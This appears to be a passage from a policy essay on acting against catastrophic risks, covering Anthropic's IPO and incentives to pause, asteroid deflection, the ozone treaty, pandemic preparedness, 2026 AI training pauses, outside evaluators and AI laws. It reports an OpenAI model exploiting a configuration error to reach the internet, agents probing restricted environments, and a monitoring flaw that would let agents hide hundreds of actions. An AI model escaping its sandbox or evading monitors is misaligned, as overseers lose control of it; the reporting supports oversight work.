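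Some of Anthropic's conduct supports it. The company limited the release of its Mythos model because it could carry out cyberattacks, possibly giving up revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*. On the day trading began, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe. But Jacob Coxon, who resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September, said that neither it nor OpenAI "is acting responsibly" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat*). The Straits Times reports that Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing power for safety work in a sample week in July. That figure can't settle the argument, because nobody knows how much risk a larger share would remove.

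Anthropic would find it hard to blame its shareholders if it failed to slow down. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public benefit. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the directors.

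Contracts are a more serious constraint. Since late 2025 Anthropic has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, regardless of how its business performs. A long pause could leave it unable to pay. But a company that signs such contracts knowing it may one day need to stop can't use them as a full excuse, because it helped to create its own inability to stop, much as Smith's doctor created his own ignorance.

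The benefits of AI offer a separate justification. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic expects advances in curing disease and higher productivity. Jonas would reject this as a reason to endanger humanity, because it seeks a better future rather than averting destruction. The argument from present people allows some added risk. If having advanced AI a year earlier would save five million lives, that would offset an added extinction risk of about 0.06% (5 million divided by 8.2 billion people). A year's delay would be justified if it lowered the risk by more than that. The five million and the 0.06% derived from it are guesses, but a developer that cites the cures should publish its own estimates.

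A developer that sincerely uses the "others will build it" defence also takes on obligations. If rivals are its only reason to continue, it has to stop when they stop and help bring about an agreement under which they would. It should say in advance which conditions would make it pause. A developer that opposed every enforceable industry-wide limit would show that competition was not its real reason for continuing.

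A company that tells investors about a danger still has a duty to everyone else. The investors who bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares in November could read the warning and decide not to buy, but most of the people at risk had no such choice. The threat of lawsuits protects them poorly. If everyone died, no court would be left to award damages, and at $1 million per life the loss would be $8,200 trillion, more than 5,000 times the roughly $1.5 trillion that Anthropic was worth at the offer price.

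## Turning a warning into protection

Acting on a forecast of disaster takes five steps, and a protection can fail at any of them.

| Step | What it takes | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the danger | A search that would find it if it exists | The first evidence is the damage |
| Assign an owner | One body with the authority and budget to act | Each agency expects another to act |
| Choose a layer | A comparison of prevention, response and resilience | All the money goes into one of them |
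| Pay | Funding that lasts through quiet years | Budgets jump after a disaster and shrink a few years later |
| Test | A target set in advance and a measured result | No possible result would have counted as failure |

### Asteroids

NASA is responsible for dealing with the asteroid threat in the United States, and Congress has given it numerical targets with deadlines. NASA met its target of finding 90% of asteroids over 1 km across only slightly late. Congress also wanted it to find 90% of those over 140 metres by 2020, but NASA has still found fewer than half. The target was specific enough for anyone to see how far the search has fallen short.

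In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one. Each orbit took 11 hours and 55 minutes, and NASA had defined success as changing that time by at least 73 seconds. The impact shortened it by about 33 minutes, which astronomers confirmed with telescopes on the ground.

DART's impact changed the speed of Dimorphos by about 2.7 millimetres a second. The same change in speed along the path of an asteroid orbiting the Sun would shift its position by roughly 250 km a year, so moving it by the radius of the Earth would take about 25 years. This method therefore depends on early detection. Debris flying off the surface supplied most of the push, so an asteroid made of different material might move less.

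### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Manufacturers disputed the forecast for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol.

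The first version of the Montreal Protocol required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. It also provided for regular scientific reviews, which governments used to tighten the limits to a near-total ban. A fund helped poorer countries switch to other chemicals. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could sell the replacements.

Scientists can check compliance by measuring the air. In 2018 they found that the concentration of one banned gas, CFC-11, was falling more slowly than it should. A year later they traced much of the extra pollution to eastern China, and emissions then dropped sharply.

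### Pandemics before 2020

In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization and the World Bank had set up, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. The forecast was good, but countries had prepared poorly. The United States had handed out about 85 million protective masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced them. In 2016 a British government exercise had found that the country was not ready for a severe pandemic, but too little changed afterwards.

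In October 2019 an index of health security ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries. Both then had higher death rates from Covid-19 than many countries ranked far below them. The index gave credit for plans, laboratories and laws, but could not measure whether leaders would use them in time.

Cost alone doesn't explain the neglect. In 2021 a panel set up by the G20 governments proposed an extra $15 billion a year in international funding for preparedness. The International Monetary Fund later estimated the economic losses from COVID-19 at $13.8 trillion by 2024. On those figures, the spending would pay for itself if it prevented one such pandemic every 920 years. But governments have to pay every year, and they don't win elections by preventing a pandemic.

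### How AI differs

| | Asteroids | Ozone | Pandemics before 2020 | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting | About $325 million for DART | Modest once replacements existed | Billions a year, including quiet years | Lost revenue, and perhaps the lead |
| Who has to act | One space agency can be enough | A few manufacturers, then all governments | Nearly every government | A few companies, and the governments of the US and China |
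| Visible harm | Craters, and a 2013 explosion over Russia that injured more than 1,000 people | The Antarctic hole | Earlier outbreaks, which most countries escaped | Break-ins by AI agents, with no mass deaths |
| Substitutes | Not needed | Other chemicals for the same uses | None | None that offers the same profits or power |

As with ozone depletion, the AI problem involves a small number of companies. But CFC manufacturers could sell the same customers a substitute, while an AI developer that slows down may lose its customers to a rival. Unusually, some of the clearest warnings about AI come from the people who build it. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

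### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after one of them exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, though routes that are harder to exploit may remain.

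Outsiders have been able to check only part of this. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

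Anthropic has delayed the main training run for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. In an announcement quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the company attributes the delay to a higher standard of security and alignment, not to any incident. Smaller-scale research continues, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026). Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve its successors' capabilities.

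Six weeks is short given how fast the work is moving. In November METR reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier (described in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). If the company made no progress for six weeks and worked at double speed for the other 46, it would achieve 2 × 46/52, or about 1.8, times as much in a year as before. Anthropic removed much of the detail from METR's report. One of Anthropic's founders accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to speed up.

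### Inspectors whom the companies choose

Both companies have given outside evaluators access, but on very different terms. Six METR employees have office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

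OpenAI announced four assessors in November. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access", but researchers told NPR that the arrangements fall far short. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, and at least one, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees outside an approved list (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article criticises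 appear in the assessors' own announcements.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should not own shares in the companies they examine. But each developer still chooses its own evaluators. This is the main weakness, because a developer may not invite back an evaluator that is too critical.

### Promises and laws

On 29 September six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls, a team to check those controls, an external auditor and a review by independent board members. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism (Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the month and to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials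 met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor, but they can judge the quality of the audit only if the company publishes it.

State law gives outsiders somewhat more. California's law on the most advanced AI, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to a state office, though as passed it did not require an independent audit. In November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The allegations are unproven, but a court, unlike METR, can order a company to hand over documents.

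The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the broadest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. These powers let someone the developer did not choose check its claims, provided the Commission has enough skilled staff.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a complete halt infeasible and undesirable but asks for legislation. His proposal would let regulators block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and would impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successors. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that the proposal names no capability thresholds. Anthropic describes its own measures as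 experiments, so it could drop them. A law would be worth much more than another voluntary pause, because it would hold Anthropic to its standards and bind its rivals too.

### What governments look for

A government has to list a danger before it can make anyone responsible for it. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required an assessment of threats to human civilisation over the next 30 years. RAND's assessment, published in 2024, covered AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. The Act also required a plan for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe and an exercise to test that plan, so the Act covered both the first and last of the five steps.

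Other countries' risk registers differ in which risks they cover. *What could go wrong?* compares five democracies and finds Switzerland's the most thorough, with entries for AI, asteroids, solar storms and supervolcanoes. Britain's covers most of the major risks but leaves out asteroids, while those of Canada, the Netherlands and New Zealand cover fewer. All five include pandemics and climate change. Small countries might reasonably leave asteroid deflection to NASA, but they would still have to feed their people after an impact.

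Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson searched the United Nations digital library in 2020 and found that nuclear war accounted for 69% of explicit mentions of existential threats, while AI, synthetic biology and supervolcanoes received little or no attention. They proposed a UN body for each major threat and another to coordinate them. Their count predates the scientific panel on AI that the General Assembly created in 2025. It also measures what officials discuss, which is a poor guide to how well they protect people.

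### When the last layer is the best buy

Suppose a disaster that blocks sunlight has a 2% chance of happening this century. If it happened, it would kill two billion people through famine and have a 1% chance of causing extinction. A government is considering three measures. A prevention programme costs $10 billion and makes the disaster 10% less likely. A food programme, with stored seed and tested plans for emergency crops, costs $1 billion and would prevent 5% of the famine deaths. A refuge for 1,000 people also costs $1 billion and has a 50% chance of keeping a viable group alive if everyone else dies.

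| Measure | Expected lives saved | Cost per life | Fall in extinction risk per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 4 million | $2,500 | 2 in a million |
| Food programme | 2 million | $500 | Not counted |
| Refuge | At most 20 | $50 million | 100 in a million |

The food programme saves the most lives for the money, even though it does nothing until prevention and response have failed. Prevention would save as many lives per dollar only if its cost fell to $2 billion. The refuge does almost nothing to save lives but is by far the cheapest way to reduce the chance of extinction, so the choice depends on whether the government mainly wants to save lives or prevent extinction.

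The result could change if the assessor counted more effects. The case for prevention would be stronger if it included the people whom the bombs would kill, and the case for resilience would be stronger if it included the food programme's value after a large volcanic eruption. Refuges work best against temporary disasters. They offer much less protection against an organism that persists in soil or AI systems that can search for survivors.

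Storing finished food for everyone is much more expensive than planning. At 1,911 kilocalories a day, a person needs about 200 kg of grain a year, so 8.2 billion people would need 1.6 billion tonnes, more than half of the world's annual grain harvest. At $250 a tonne, the grain alone would cost about $410 billion, and a government that bought it quickly would raise prices and cause hunger now.

### Protections that create dangers

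Solar geoengineering would cool the planet with sunlight-reflecting particles, but warming could return quickly if the flights that supply them stopped. If the particles had been offsetting 1.5 °C of warming and it returned within ten years, the world would warm six times as fast as it does today. A short interruption would do little harm because the particles stay up for about a year, which would give countries with spare aircraft time to resume the flights. But a war or pandemic bad enough to stop the flights for years would probably also disable the spare aircraft.

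The ozone treaty led many manufacturers to replace CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments amended the treaty in 2016 to limit those too. Asteroid deflection carries a similar risk, since a state that can push an asteroid away from the Earth might also be able to push one towards it. This is a weak argument against deflection, because suitable asteroids are so few and the delays so long that they would make impractical weapons.

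Safety tests on AI can also reveal new ways to cause harm. While OpenAI's agents were testing its defences in September, the company found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program, that would let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version, so users were still exposed.
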